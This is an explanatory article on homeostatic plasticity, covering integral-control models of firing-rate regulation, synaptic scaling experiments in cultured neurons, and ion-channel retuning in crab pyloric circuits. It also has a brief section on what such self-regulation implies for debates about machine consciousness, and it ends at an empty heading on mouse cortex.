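# Homeostatic plasticity: how neurons regulate their own activity, and whether it matters for experience

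## What it means for a neuron to regulate its own activity

Homeostatic plasticity is the slow adjustment by which a nerve cell offsets a lasting change in its own activity. When a cell fires less than usual for many hours, its incoming connections strengthen or its membrane becomes easier to excite, and its firing rises back towards the earlier level. When it fires more than usual, the opposite happens. The idea came to neuroscience from physiology, where Claude Bernard described how the body keeps its internal conditions steady and Walter Cannon later coined the word "homeostasis" for it. The standard example is a mammal's body temperature, which stays near 37°C in both cold and warm air.

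A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, the cell produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels to its contacts with other cells, called synapses. There the spike releases a chemical transmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell and pushes that cell's voltage towards the threshold (at an excitatory synapse) or away from it (at an inhibitory one). The voltage changes because charged atoms cross the membrane through ion channels, which are protein pores that open and close. The number and kinds of channels in a neuron largely determine its intrinsic excitability, which is how readily it fires spikes in response to a given input. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, in hertz (Hz).

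Miller and Cannon (2018), in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, explain that a neuron needs to regulate its firing rate because it responds little to changes in input when the rate is near zero or near its maximum. Each spike also uses energy. A warm-blooded animal's temperature must stay close to its average, but a neuron's firing rate has to vary with its input, because a neuron that always fired at exactly 5 Hz would carry no information. The neuron therefore needs to hold its average rate steady over a long period. Its rate follows its input within about 10 milliseconds, while homeostatic changes take at least tens of minutes, and probably several hours, to become measurable, so fast signals pass through before the correction can weaken them.

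### Why learning needs a counterforce

Much of learning depends on changes in the strength of synapses. The best-known rule for these changes, from the psychologist Donald Hebb, is that when two neurons fire together, the connection between them strengthens. This rule creates positive feedback. Suppose a single synapse of strength w has a constant input x, so the output is y = wx. If w grows in proportion to x times y, doubling w doubles both the output and the rate at which w grows. The strength therefore rises exponentially, and the rule sets no limit on it.

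*The Self-Tuning Neuron* (Turrigiano, 2008) describes a less obvious failure that accompanies this one. Once a few strong inputs make the cell fire often, other inputs that had little to do with its firing coincide with it more often, and they strengthen too. The cell ends up near its maximum rate and loses the selectivity that made the rule useful for storing anything. Modellers met the problem as soon as they built networks with such rules, and they put in limits by hand. *Stable Yet Plastic* (McMurray, 2023) recounts that it was unclear whether anything in biology corresponded to those limits.

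Synaptic scaling is one way a neuron might regulate its own activity. If the neuron fires too much, all its excitatory synapses weaken by the same factor. For example, synapses with strengths of 4 and 2 might weaken to 2 and 1. The neuron then fires less, but the first synapse is still twice as strong as the second, which preserves the information stored in their relative strengths. The first experiments, in cultured neurons, found changes of this kind over many hours.

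Synaptic scaling takes many hours, which may be too slow to keep activity stable. In *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, Zenke and Gerstner (2017) start from Oja's rule, which adds a braking term to Hebb's rule. The brake weakens every synapse in proportion to its own strength and to the square of the neuron's output, so it always catches up with the growth. It works because it responds to the current output. When they replaced the current output with an average reaching further into the past, the synaptic strengths began to oscillate, and with slow enough feedback the strengths in this kind of model grow without limit. In a simulated network with a learning rule fitted to biological data, feedback had to act within seconds to minutes to keep activity stable. Zenke and Gerstner allow that any such figure may be off by a factor of 5 or 10, but think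 a factor of 100 unlikely. Even ten times one minute is much shorter than the hours that scaling takes. They conclude that some faster process must stabilise activity, while the slow kind fine-tunes the circuit.

That conclusion depends on how much of the time learning occurs. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* notes that models that need a fast brake typically assume that synapses change continuously, whereas the brain tightly regulates when they can change. If synapses strengthen only in short episodes, slow correction between episodes might be enough. So the textbook account, in which homeostatic plasticity keeps Hebbian learning from running away, may well be only half right, though nobody disputes that some counterforce is needed.

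### A controller with numbers

The terms used to describe this regulation come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. The set point is the level to which a regulated quantity returns after a disturbance. A sensor tracks that quantity, the error is the gap between the set point and the tracked value, and an effector changes in a way that reduces the error. O'Leary and Wyllie (2011) complain in *Neuronal homeostasis* that summaries of the subject too often lose the subtleties of control theory.

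Let a neuron's firing rate be r = gI. Here I is the drive reaching it from other cells and g is its gain, the number of hertz it produces per unit of drive. Let the gain change according to

dg/dt = η(r* − r),

where r* is the set point and η fixes the speed of correction. Apart from notation, this is the equation Miller and Cannon use for the strength of a neuron's excitatory synapses.

The neuron starts at its set point of 5 Hz, with a gain of 0.5 and a drive of 10. Then the drive falls to 5 and stays there. The rate immediately drops to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 Hz, which leaves an error of 2.5 Hz. With η = 0.02 per hertz per hour, the gain begins to rise by 0.05 an hour. As the gain rises, the rate recovers, so the error shrinks and the correction slows. Combining the two equations gives dr/dt = ηI(r* − r), so the error shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 1/(0.02 × 5) = 10 hours. The rate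 is about 4.1 Hz after 10 hours and about 4.8 Hz after a day. It settles at 5 Hz with a gain of 1.0, although the drive is still half its original value.

This is integral control. The gain equals its starting value plus η times the accumulated error, and it stops changing only when the error is zero. A controller that responded only to the current error would leave some of it uncorrected. If the gain were 0.5 plus 0.1 for each hertz of current error, for example, the rate would settle at about 3.3 Hz, because only a remaining error could keep the gain above 0.5.

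However, because the correction accumulates, the neuron overshoots if the drive returns to 10 after the gain has reached 1.0. It then fires at 10 Hz, twice its set point, until the gain comes down over the following hours. If the drive falls to zero, no gain can restore the rate, and the gain climbs by 0.1 an hour until it reaches some physical limit.

Real neurons may not follow this equation. Engineers also use on-off control, as in a household thermostat, where the correction switches on past a threshold and off at the set point. *Wherefore Art Thou, Homeo(stasis)?* describes this alongside control that responds to both the size and the persistence of the error. The case for integration in neurons, as *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* (2023) puts it, is that a neuron's excitability depends on all the channels it has inserted into its membrane minus those it has lost through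 turnover, so the number of channels is a running total.

O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, turn this into a model with a sensor and a set point. Calcium enters a neuron through voltage-dependent channels when the cell is active, so its average calcium level follows its average activity. In the model, calcium sets the rate at which the cell makes an enzyme, while the enzyme breaks down at a constant rate. The enzyme level is therefore steady only at the calcium concentration where production equals breakdown, which is the set point. At any other concentration the enzyme level rises or falls, changing how much messenger RNA, and so how much channel protein, the cell produces.

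The set point in this model is the ratio of two reaction rates, and no molecule stores the figure 5 Hz. The cell regulates its calcium directly and its firing rate indirectly. The model shows how a cell could have a set point, but not how real cells get theirs. *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility* describes the understanding of that question as "still rudimentary".

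In the worked example "gain" stood for anything that changes how strongly a neuron responds. Biology has several effectors that could play the part:

- Excitatory synapses: the receiving cell adds or removes transmitter receptors, which makes each input stronger or weaker.
- Inhibitory synapses: on the main excitatory cells of the cortex, these change in the opposite direction to the excitatory ones.
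- Transmitter release: the sending side of the synapse releases more or less transmitter.
- Ion channels: the cell changes the number or mix of its channels, and with it its intrinsic excitability.

Having several effectors makes regulation more robust, but giving each its own controller creates a problem. If one controller has a target of 10 Hz and another has a target of 15 Hz, both errors can't be zero at once, so the controllers work against each other and their corrections grow without limit, which engineers call wind-up. O'Leary and colleagues infer that a single master regulator should govern all the channels, because independent set points seem unlikely to match by chance.

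Miller and Cannon find that two controllers can coexist if the firing rate fluctuates much faster than either controller acts and the controllers respond to different features of the rate. In their simulation, one controller adjusts the spike threshold until the mean rate is 10 Hz, and the other adjusts synaptic strength until the average of the squared rate is 15², or 225. Together these fix the variance at 225 − 100 = 125, so the neuron keeps a useful range of responses as well as a suitable average rate. When they swapped the two targets, meeting both would have required a negative variance, and wind-up returned. Wind-up therefore rules out some combinations of controllers, but a neuron could still have more than one.

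### Two questions and two views of consciousness

Besides keeping their firing in range, neurons have to balance their energy use against their supply and control their volume, and they use the same ion channels and pumps for these tasks as for signalling. This raises the question of whether neural signalling partly serves to maintain the cell that signals. If some spikes happen because of the cell's own condition, then describing the brain only in terms of messages between cells is incomplete.

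The other question is whether adding homeostatic terms to an artificial network would reproduce whatever in this self-regulation is relevant to experience. A creature has experience, in this sense, if there is something it is like to be that creature. The answer depends largely on which of two views is right.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. On this view, the material matters only insofar as it can carry them out.

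In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term for a somewhat different view, that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states and do not reduce to them.

Seth points out that even a single neuron continuously maintains its own physical integrity. If its signalling is bound up with that work, he argues, it becomes harder to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. A functionalist could reply that the controller above is a line of arithmetic that any computer can run, and that if self-regulation matters to experience because of its feedback, a programmer can add the feedback. Seth would answer that simulating a process does not in general produce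 the thing simulated, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet.

The disagreement is over which feature of neuronal self-regulation matters for experience. One candidate is the return to a set point, which machines already have. Another is that the system keeps remaking its own material parts, which the equation for g does not capture because none of its terms represent production or repair. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, and that a property machines can share does not support biological naturalism's case against conscious machines.

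### Three things "regulates itself" can mean

The claim that a neuron regulates itself can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that something, not necessarily the neuron itself, returns the neuron's firing rate to a set point. Observing the rate recover is enough to establish this.

A stronger claim is that each neuron regulates itself, using a sensor and effectors inside the cell. According to Turrigiano, a neuron's synapses might respond to the cell's own firing, to signalling at each synapse separately, or to a substance that many neurons or glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) release when activity across the whole network changes. The standard experiments could not distinguish these possibilities, because adding a drug to the dish or depriving a sense organ changes the activity of every neuron at once. A stable network also does not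 prove that there is a network-level controller. In the model of O'Leary and colleagues, neurons that each follow their own calcium rule form a stable rhythm-producing circuit.

The claim that regulation benefits the cell matters most to the philosophical dispute. *The calcitron* gives some reason to believe it, mentioning that too much firing can exhaust a neuron's resources and may kill it. But the paper also mentions the stability of the circuit, and a mechanism could evolve because it helps the animal while doing little for the individual cell. Even a working controller doesn't guarantee a benefit to the cell or the animal. When O'Leary and colleagues removed particular ion channels from their model neurons, the feedback compensated completely in some cases but itself caused the loss of function in others.

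## Silenced neurons in a dish and synaptic scaling

Most of what neuroscientists know about synaptic scaling comes from neurons grown in a dish, where a drug can change the activity of every cell for days. In the first experiments, published in 1998, researchers treated cultures of cortical neurons for two days with tetrodotoxin (TTX), which blocks the sodium channels neurons need to spike. The cells' excitatory synapses became stronger. Other cultures received bicuculline, which blocks the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Without inhibition, the neurons fired more at first, but over 48 hours their excitatory synapses weakened and their firing returned close to the level in untreated cultures.

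The bicuculline cultures are the better evidence for homeostasis, because their firing rate returned toward normal. The cells in TTX strengthened their synapses, but this couldn't restore their firing, because TTX blocks spikes however strong the synapses become.

### What the electrode measures

Most excitatory synapses use the transmitter glutamate, which the sending cell stores in small packets. Sometimes a synapse releases a single packet without a spike. The glutamate opens AMPA receptors, the channels that carry most fast excitatory signals, and an electrode on the receiving cell records a brief "miniature" current of 10 to 20 picoamperes (pA). The size of these currents depends mainly on how many AMPA receptors are opposite the release site, while their frequency depends on how many synapses are active and how readily they release transmitter. In scaling, the size changes, often without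 a change in frequency, so researchers look for the cause in the receiving cell.

Silencing usually increases the size of miniature currents by between a third and a half. Fong, Newman and colleagues (2015), in *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking*, recorded an average of 12.8 pA in untreated rat cultures and 18.8 pA after 24 hours of TTX. Miniature currents are only a proxy for the signals that a spike produces, though. *Homeostatic regulation of spontaneous and evoked synaptic transmission in two steps* reports that TTX increased miniature currents in hippocampal cultures from 11.6 to 15.6 pA but did not increase the currents evoked by a spike in a neighbouring neuron. If that is common, a cell's miniature currents could grow while the drive it receives from other neurons' spikes increases little.

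### One factor for every synapse?

The 1998 experiments suggested that each synapse changed in proportion to its initial strength. To see why this matters, suppose a neuron has synapses with strengths 1, 2 and 4. Input pattern A uses only the third synapse and delivers a drive of 4. Pattern B uses the first two and delivers 3, so the cell responds more to A, as a result of past learning. If every strength doubles, to 2, 4 and 8, then A delivers 8 and B delivers 6. The cell is more excitable, but the ratio between the two drives is still 4 to 3. If each synapse instead gained 2, the strengths would be 3, 4 and 6. A would then deliver 6 and B 7, so the cell would respond more to B, reversing the preference it had learned.

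To test for a common factor, researchers sort the miniature currents from treated and untreated cultures by size and pair them in order. Fong and colleagues plotted the pairs from cultures in which they had blocked AMPA receptors. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, so the team concluded that scaling was multiplicative. Some of the same researchers later reanalyzed those data in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* (Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues, 2024), dividing each treated current by its untreated partner. A common factor would have given the same ratio for every pair, but the ratio rose from about 1.2 for small currents to about 1.5 for large ones.

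Both results can be true of the same data, because a straight line implies a single factor only if it passes through zero. If treated currents equalled 1.5 times the untreated ones minus 1.5 pA, for example, the plot would be straight, but a 5 pA current would grow by a factor of 1.2 and a 20 pA current by a factor of about 1.4. Laboratories still disagree about whether a single factor applies. *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* also found a non-multiplicative increase after TTX, whereas *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors* found a uniform one.

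If the scaling factors ranged from 1.2 to 1.5, synapses with strengths of 1, 2 and 4 might end up at 1.2, 2.7 and 6. Their order would stay the same, but the strongest would be five times as strong as the weakest instead of four. This scaling would exaggerate what the cell had learned, which is a milder problem than erasing it. But the method can't show how much any particular cell retains, because it compares different cells in different dishes and doesn't follow individual synapses through the treatment.

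### From less calcium to more receptors

In the standard account, the cell detects its silence through calcium, which falls in the cell body when spiking stops. This drop reduces the activity of CaMKIV, an enzyme found mostly in the nucleus that controls CREB and other proteins that switch genes on and off. *Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity* reviews the evidence that this enzyme is a cause of scaling. When researchers gave neurons a defective form of CaMKIV that interferes with the normal one, the synapses scaled up as if the cell had fallen silent. A permanently active form scaled them down.

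The steps between the genes and the synapse are less clear. *Phosphorylation by CaMKIV regulates the transcriptional repressor activity and half-life of REST/NRSF* confirms that neurons with less CaMKIV have larger miniature currents, and that the effect depends partly on REST, a protein that represses genes. BDNF, a growth factor that active neurons release, also has a role, since adding it to silenced cultures prevented the strengthening. Scaffold proteins that hold receptors at the synapse matter too. According to *Circuit-level theories for sensory dysfunction in autism*, cultures from mice that lack one of them, Shank3, do not scale up at all.

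The last step, an increase in AMPA receptors at the synapse, has the widest support, but researchers still dispute which receptors the cell adds. AMPA receptors with a subunit called GluA2 generally keep calcium out, and those without it let calcium in. *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling* reports that TTX raised the average miniature current from 19.7 to 28.0 pA and that a drug that blocks the calcium-permeable receptors lowered it to 21.3 pA, so most of the increase came from those receptors. The same drug had no effect on the enlarged currents in the *miR‐124* experiments, which suggests that those cells had added receptors with GluA2.

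Scaling down uses partly different molecules. When neurons fire a lot, they make a protein called Arc, which helps the cell pull AMPA receptors back inside. *Activity-Regulated Cytoskeleton-Associated Protein Controls AMPAR Endocytosis* shows that Arc does this by binding to AP-2, part of the cell's ordinary machinery for taking in pieces of its membrane.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cultures. Scaling also occurs in living animals, but *CaMKIV Signaling Is Not Essential for the Maintenance of Intrinsic or Synaptic Properties in Mouse Visual Cortex* found that intact cortex can keep its synapses and excitability normal without CaMKIV. The enzyme may still matter when activity is disturbed, or other pathways may compensate for its absence.

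### Spikes or transmission

When TTX stops every neuron in a dish from spiking, each one also loses nearly all of its glutamate input, a side effect that the standard account tends to leave out. A neuron might therefore be responding to the loss of its own spikes or to the loss of that input.

Fong and colleagues compared TTX with CNQX, a drug that blocks AMPA receptors directly. They grew rat cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes so they could count spikes throughout the 24 hours of treatment. TTX left about 1% of the earlier firing and CNQX left 46%. Miniature currents still rose by similar amounts, to 146.8% of control after TTX and 142.9% after CNQX, whereas TTX should have produced much more scaling if lost spikes were the trigger. Across individual cultures, the drop in firing did not correlate with the amount of scaling.

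On its own this comparison is weak, as Fong and colleagues acknowledge, because the response might reach its maximum once firing falls below some threshold. So they blocked AMPA receptors and used light to restore the neurons' firing, having inserted the gene for a light-sensitive channel with a virus. Every 10 milliseconds a computer compared the culture's firing rate with its rate before the drug, and it flashed a blue light whenever the accumulated shortfall was above zero. This is a form of integral control, run from outside the cells. The stimulation restored the firing rate, the bursts in which cultured neurons typically fire, and the pulses of calcium in the cell bodies. The synapses still scaled up, by an amount indistinguishable from that in CNQX cultures without the light.

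They also tried the reverse, adding cyclothiazide to cultures silenced with TTX. Cyclothiazide makes AMPA receptors respond more strongly to any packets of glutamate that still arrive. The neurons fired no spikes, but their synapses scaled up less than under TTX alone.

Fong and colleagues propose that each synapse may compensate for its own loss of input. A drug in the bath silences every synapse at once, so thousands of local corrections would look like a single cell-wide adjustment. *Miniature neurotransmission stabilizes synaptic function* gives this some independent support. Its experiments showed that blocking the NMDA-type glutamate receptors that respond to single packets of transmitter speeds up scaling, through new proteins made locally in the dendrites, the branches that receive input. Fong and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the receptors doing the sensing are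 on glia.

### The case for spikes

The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments that altered the firing of single neurons. Researchers puffed TTX onto the cell bodies of individual neurons, which stopped those cells from spiking while their synapses went on receiving normal input. Within hours, AMPA receptors accumulated at the synapses. Blocking transmission at a patch of synapses did not have this effect. Another group used light to make individual neurons spike more, and those neurons' miniature currents shrank. Joseph and Turrigiano, writing after Fong and colleagues, still describe CaMKIV as a sensor of firing.

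Defenders can also point out that the light experiment shows that lost transmission is enough to cause scaling, but doesn't rule out that lost spikes are enough too. The cyclothiazide experiment addresses this only partly, because the synapses still grew somewhat. Fong and colleagues attribute that growth to the drug having only partly restored transmission, but lost firing would explain it equally well. Both sets of experiments could also be right if the possible sensors that Turrigiano listed work in parallel.

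Fong and colleagues respond that the puffing experiments measured fluorescent receptors in the first few hours, while their own experiments measured currents after a full day. They also say that nobody had monitored firing in the earlier cultures. These differences might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Inhibitory synapses follow firing more closely

A neuron that has fallen silent can also recover by weakening the synapses that inhibit it. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues repeated the light experiment in mouse cultures and measured inhibitory currents. Both TTX and CNQX cut these currents to about half, and nearly all of them shrank by the same factor. When light restored firing under CNQX, the currents stayed at their normal size. Cyclothiazide had no effect on the reduction under TTX. Bicuculline, which blocks inhibitory receptors, increased the currents by about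 half. If a neuron sensed its firing through the activity of its inhibitory receptors, blocking them should have reduced the currents, as silence did. The increase fits a direct response to firing, although a synapse that compensated for its own lost input would have strengthened too.

Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues conclude that inhibitory scaling has the properties neuroscientists first attributed to excitatory scaling: it follows firing and preserves relative strengths. The evidence from restored firing is strong, but the evidence from raised firing is weaker because the increase in firing under bicuculline was not statistically significant at any time they checked. They also failed to reproduce excitatory scaling in these cultures with half the CNQX dose used in the 2015 study. They take this as further evidence that the two kinds of scaling have different triggers, which it may be, but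 it also means they could not test whether light prevented one kind but not the other in the same dish.

*Enhanced Synaptic Inhibition in the Dorsolateral Geniculate Nucleus* notes that inhibitory scaling works without CaMKIV. This is another difficulty for the standard account, because inhibitory scaling is the kind of scaling that follows firing most closely, yet it does not use the molecule that is supposed to sense firing.

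### Gaining and losing synapses

A neuron can also change how many synapses it has. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, small protrusions on the dendrites. Experiments on silenced neurons have often found fewer spines, although a neuron that made up for lost activity by adding synapses would grow more.

The degree of silencing may explain the conflict. In *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2025) treated slices of mouse hippocampus with NBQX, another AMPA receptor blocker, for three days and imaged the same stretches of dendrite before and after. Spine density increased at a low dose, which weakened transmission, but decreased at a dose 250 times higher, which blocked transmission almost completely.

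They then simulated a network of 12,500 neurons in which excitatory cells gain synapses at moderate activity and lose them when activity is either above 7.9 Hz or close to zero. The upper limit is a stable set point, but a cell that falls below the lower limit loses synapses, receives less input and then loses more synapses. In the simulation, silenced cells disconnected from the network entirely.

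Adding synaptic scaling to the model could rescue the silenced cells. As they lost synapses, scaling strengthened the remaining ones until input from active neighbours made the cells fire again, and then new synapses grew. The rescue failed when scaling was half as strong. The recovered cells fired in abnormal synchrony, which Lu and colleagues connect to the epilepsy that can follow brain injury. Scaling and spine growth can evidently compensate for each other. But the model assumes that each cell senses its own firing through calcium, so its success is not evidence that real cells do.

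### Whose activity does the cell track?

The most direct test is to quiet one neuron and leave its neighbours alone. Fong and colleagues cite two studies that did this by making individual neurons produce extra potassium channels, which hold the voltage away from the threshold for a spike. The cells fired less and then recovered over a few days, but their miniature currents did not scale up. Each neuron, or the synapses onto it, must have detected a change in that particular cell. The neurons compensated in some other way, perhaps by changing their ion channels or by receiving more transmitter.

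The same manipulation in a single hippocampal neuron did not weaken its inhibitory synapses either. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues suggest that inhibitory scaling may require many cells to become silent at the same time, with a released substance such as BDNF carrying the signal. However, other researchers found that bicuculline no longer strengthened a neuron's inhibitory synapses if they kept that neuron's own voltage low.

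Synaptic scaling is therefore poor evidence that a cell tracks its own firing. Synapses seem to strengthen after silencing largely because transmission is lost, and inhibitory synapses may weaken in response to the firing of the whole network. The weakening of excitatory synapses is better evidence, because extra spikes in one neuron were enough to cause it. The bicuculline cultures did return to their earlier firing rate, but if Fong and colleagues are right, much of the apparent self-regulation by neurons comes from individual synapses maintaining their own strength.

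## Crab neurons and the retuning of ion channels

Changes in a neuron's ion channels, called plasticity of intrinsic excitability, may explain how neurons recovered when researchers quieted them one at a time. Much of the evidence for such changes comes from the stomach neurons of crabs and lobsters.

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells, contains the pyloric circuit, which controls the muscles between the stomach and the hindgut. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* describes three electrically coupled cells that act as the circuit's pacemaker: one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons. They fire in bursts and rhythmically inhibit the other cells. After each pacemaker burst, the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires, then the group of pyloric (PY) neurons, and the cycle repeats. The bursts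 must come in this order for the muscles to work properly.

A neuron can't preserve this rhythm just by keeping the channels it has. Neurons replace their channels and receptors over hours to weeks, according to *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, and they also grow. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020) point out in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* that pyloric neurons burst in the same way in juvenile and adult lobsters, although the adult's cells are many times larger.

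### Recovery after isolation

*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (Stolting and Beer, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers take pyloric neurons out of the ganglion and keep them in a dish. The cells first fall silent, and a current that raises their voltage makes them fire a steady train of single spikes. After three days the same current produces normal-looking bursts. An isolated cell has no synaptic inputs to strengthen, so this is better evidence than the silenced cultures that a neuron regulates itself.

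The whole circuit recovers too. If researchers cut or block the nerves that bring it input, its rhythm stops and then returns over several days. The rhythm may appear and vanish several times before it settles.

Mammalian neurons also adjust their excitability. Desai and colleagues showed in 1999 that cultured rat cortical neurons become more excitable after a period of silence. O'Leary and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a neuron can increase some conductances while reducing others. A conductance here is the current that all the channels of one type can pass at a given voltage, so it depends mainly on how many of those channels the cell has.

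### Calcium as a stand-in for activity

Most models of this recovery use calcium to represent the cell's activity. Liu and colleagues published an influential one in 1998, and *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* restates its equation:

τ dg_i/dt = [A_i(F* − F) + B_i(S* − S) + C_i(D* − D)] g_i

Here g_i is the conductance of channel type i. F, S and D are sensors that follow the calcium current over fast, slow and very slow timescales, and the starred letters are their targets. The coefficients A_i, B_i and C_i are 1, 0 or −1 and determine how each channel type responds to each sensor. If only the slow sensor is below its target, conductance increases for the two types of calcium channel and for a channel that carries inward current when the cell is far below threshold, because B_i is 1 for these types. B_i is −1 for the three types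 of potassium channel, which reduce the cell's activity, so their conductances decrease.

Liu and colleagues used three sensors because steady spiking and bursting can produce the same average calcium. O'Leary and colleagues later managed with one. In simplified form, their model is:

τ_i dm_i/dt = C* − C

τ_g dg_i/dt = m_i − g_i

C is the average calcium concentration, C* is its target, and m_i is the amount of messenger RNA for channel type i. The first equation is integral control, with messenger RNA as the running total. In the second, m_i represents the production of new channels and −g_i the loss of old ones. Unlike the simple equation for a neuron's gain, this model includes the replacement of parts, and a computer can run it just as easily. When calcium reaches its target, the cell keeps making channels at the same rate as it loses them.

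The constants τ_i determine the proportions of the channel types. If one type has a τ of 1 and another has a τ of 3, the same accumulated error adds three times as much of the first, so the cell ends up with the two in a ratio of 3 to 1.

A neuron can recover its normal activity after growing without measuring its size. Suppose it has two conductances, of 60 and 20 in some unit, and its membrane doubles in area. Its electrical behaviour depends on conductance per unit of area, which halves, as if the original cell's conductances had fallen to 30 and 10. The cell goes silent, calcium drops below its target, and messenger RNA accumulates. The cell then inserts new channels in the same 3 to 1 ratio until its conductances reach 120 and 40. This restores the original channel density, and the neuron fires as before.

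Recovery is less exact when a neuron's calcium can reach the target at more than one channel density. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues examined 635 model bursting neurons. At about 80% of the points where regulation could settle, the burst period and the share of each cycle spent bursting were within 20% of their original values.

Other disturbances are harder to undo. When O'Leary and colleagues silenced the pacemaker in their model pyloric circuit by adding a leak through the membrane, the rhythm returned in 93.5% of the networks. But in a separate model of a single pacemaker cell, the same leak left the burst period 47% longer after regulation, because adding channels in a fixed ratio can't cancel a leak exactly. They searched 38,400 sets of constants and found one that kept the period within 5% of normal. In that set, three channel types changed in the opposite direction to the others,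 much as in mature neurons. They suggest that a neuron may use one set of rates while it develops and another to maintain itself.

### Many mixtures, one rhythm

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when structurally different systems produce the same result. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell pyloric circuit, varying its synapses and channels. Very different versions produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

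A database of models can show what is possible, but not what animals actually do. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether the approach is adequate for determining how real circuits are built. Measurements have since strengthened the conclusion. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the parameters that matter to the crab's circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals. All the animals cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but the differences show at the extremes, where their circuits fail in different ways.

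This variation follows a pattern. When researchers measured messenger RNA in single neurons of the ganglion, the amounts for different channels were linearly correlated, with slopes that depended on the cell type. O'Leary and colleagues' model predicts this because its neurons differ in how many channels they have but keep the ratios fixed. It also predicts that each slope equals the ratio of the two channels' expression rates, but nobody had measured those rates in single neurons when the paper came out.

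Degeneracy means that neurons with different mixes of ion channels can meet the same activity target. Stolting and Beer note that recovered pyloric circuits often have different conductances from those they had before the disturbance. The cell restores a level of activity but may not return to its earlier physical state.

### When compensation does harm

When O'Leary and colleagues deleted channels from model neurons, the same rule sometimes restored normal activity and sometimes made matters worse. In one pacemaker, removing the channel that carries the inward current silenced the cell, calcium fell, and the remaining channels increased until the cell burst again. In another, removing a fast type of calcium channel also silenced the cell. Regulation brought calcium back to its target, but the neuron then fired steadily instead of bursting. In a third model, which normally fired steadily,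 removing the fast calcium channel made the cell fire faster, and regulation then silenced it.

In all three cases the controller returned average calcium to its target. But deleting a calcium channel changes how much calcium enters with each spike, so the old target now corresponds to a different pattern of firing. Similarly, if a thermostat's thermometer starts to read 5 degrees too low, the thermostat will keep the room 5 degrees too warm.

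Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues found that this weakness to channel deletions comes with the ability to compensate for growth. A rule that changes all channels in a fixed ratio can undo a disturbance that scales them all together, but a deletion changes the ratio. Some disturbances in their model had little effect at first and became harmful only after the cell compensated for them. If real neurons behave this way, part of the damage from a mutation in a channel gene could come from the cell's response to it. The review *Genetic Convergence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* notes that compensation may partly restore average activity while disturbing the circuit in other ways.

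But real neurons may have more than one way to compensate. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* reports that loss of the Shal potassium channel in fruit flies triggers a change in gene expression specific to that channel, apparently without requiring a change in activity. A neuron that can detect a missing channel directly would not depend on calcium alone, so the single-sensor models would overstate its vulnerability.

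### How a local rule can preserve the order of firing

The recovered circuits fire in the right order, even though a neuron's average activity does not indicate when it fires relative to its neighbours. If the LP and PY neurons swapped places in the cycle, their averages could stay the same, but the stomach would malfunction.

Stolting and Beer studied how this is possible in a model with three units, standing for PD, LP and PY. Each unit has an output between 0 and 1 and a bias that sets how excitable it is. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and mutates the best candidates, to produce 100 different circuits with the correct rhythm. They then evolved regulators that adjusted the biases of LP and PD. Each regulator could use only the average output of the unit it was adjusting, and it corrected the bias whenever that average left a target range.

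For 71 of the circuits, at least one regulator restored the rhythm after every disturbance tested. For 26, regulators restored it after only some disturbances, and for 3 they always failed.

Whether the circuit recovers its rhythm depends on which states its regulator can reach. Suppose the targets are 0.26 for LP and 0.38 for PD, roughly the share of each cycle that these cells spend bursting in real lobsters. The biases can settle only where both cells' averages match their targets. If every such state within reach has the bursts in the right order, the circuit recovers its rhythm whenever it settles. If a disordered or motionless state has the same two averages, the circuit may settle there instead, depending on the disturbance. Nearly all the evolved regulators had narrow target ranges because a wide range lets the circuit settle in more of these wrong states.

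Regulation can also fail because of the connections between cells. In one circuit, making LP more excitable lowered its average activity through its effects on the other two units, so each correction pushed the cell further from its target. Regulating PY as well solved most of these problems, and 99 of the 100 circuits then had a regulator that always worked. In some of these cases, the biases kept cycling through values that all produced the correct rhythm.

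Stolting and Beer disturbed only the biases that the regulators controlled, which makes recovery easier than it would be after the loss of a synapse, for example. Their result still answers the objection that cells under purely local control couldn't preserve a pattern they can't detect. It also shows how a set point inside a cell can serve something outside it, since the algorithm selected targets because they restored the rhythm, regardless of the cell's condition.

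### Excitability in single neurons of the mouse cortex

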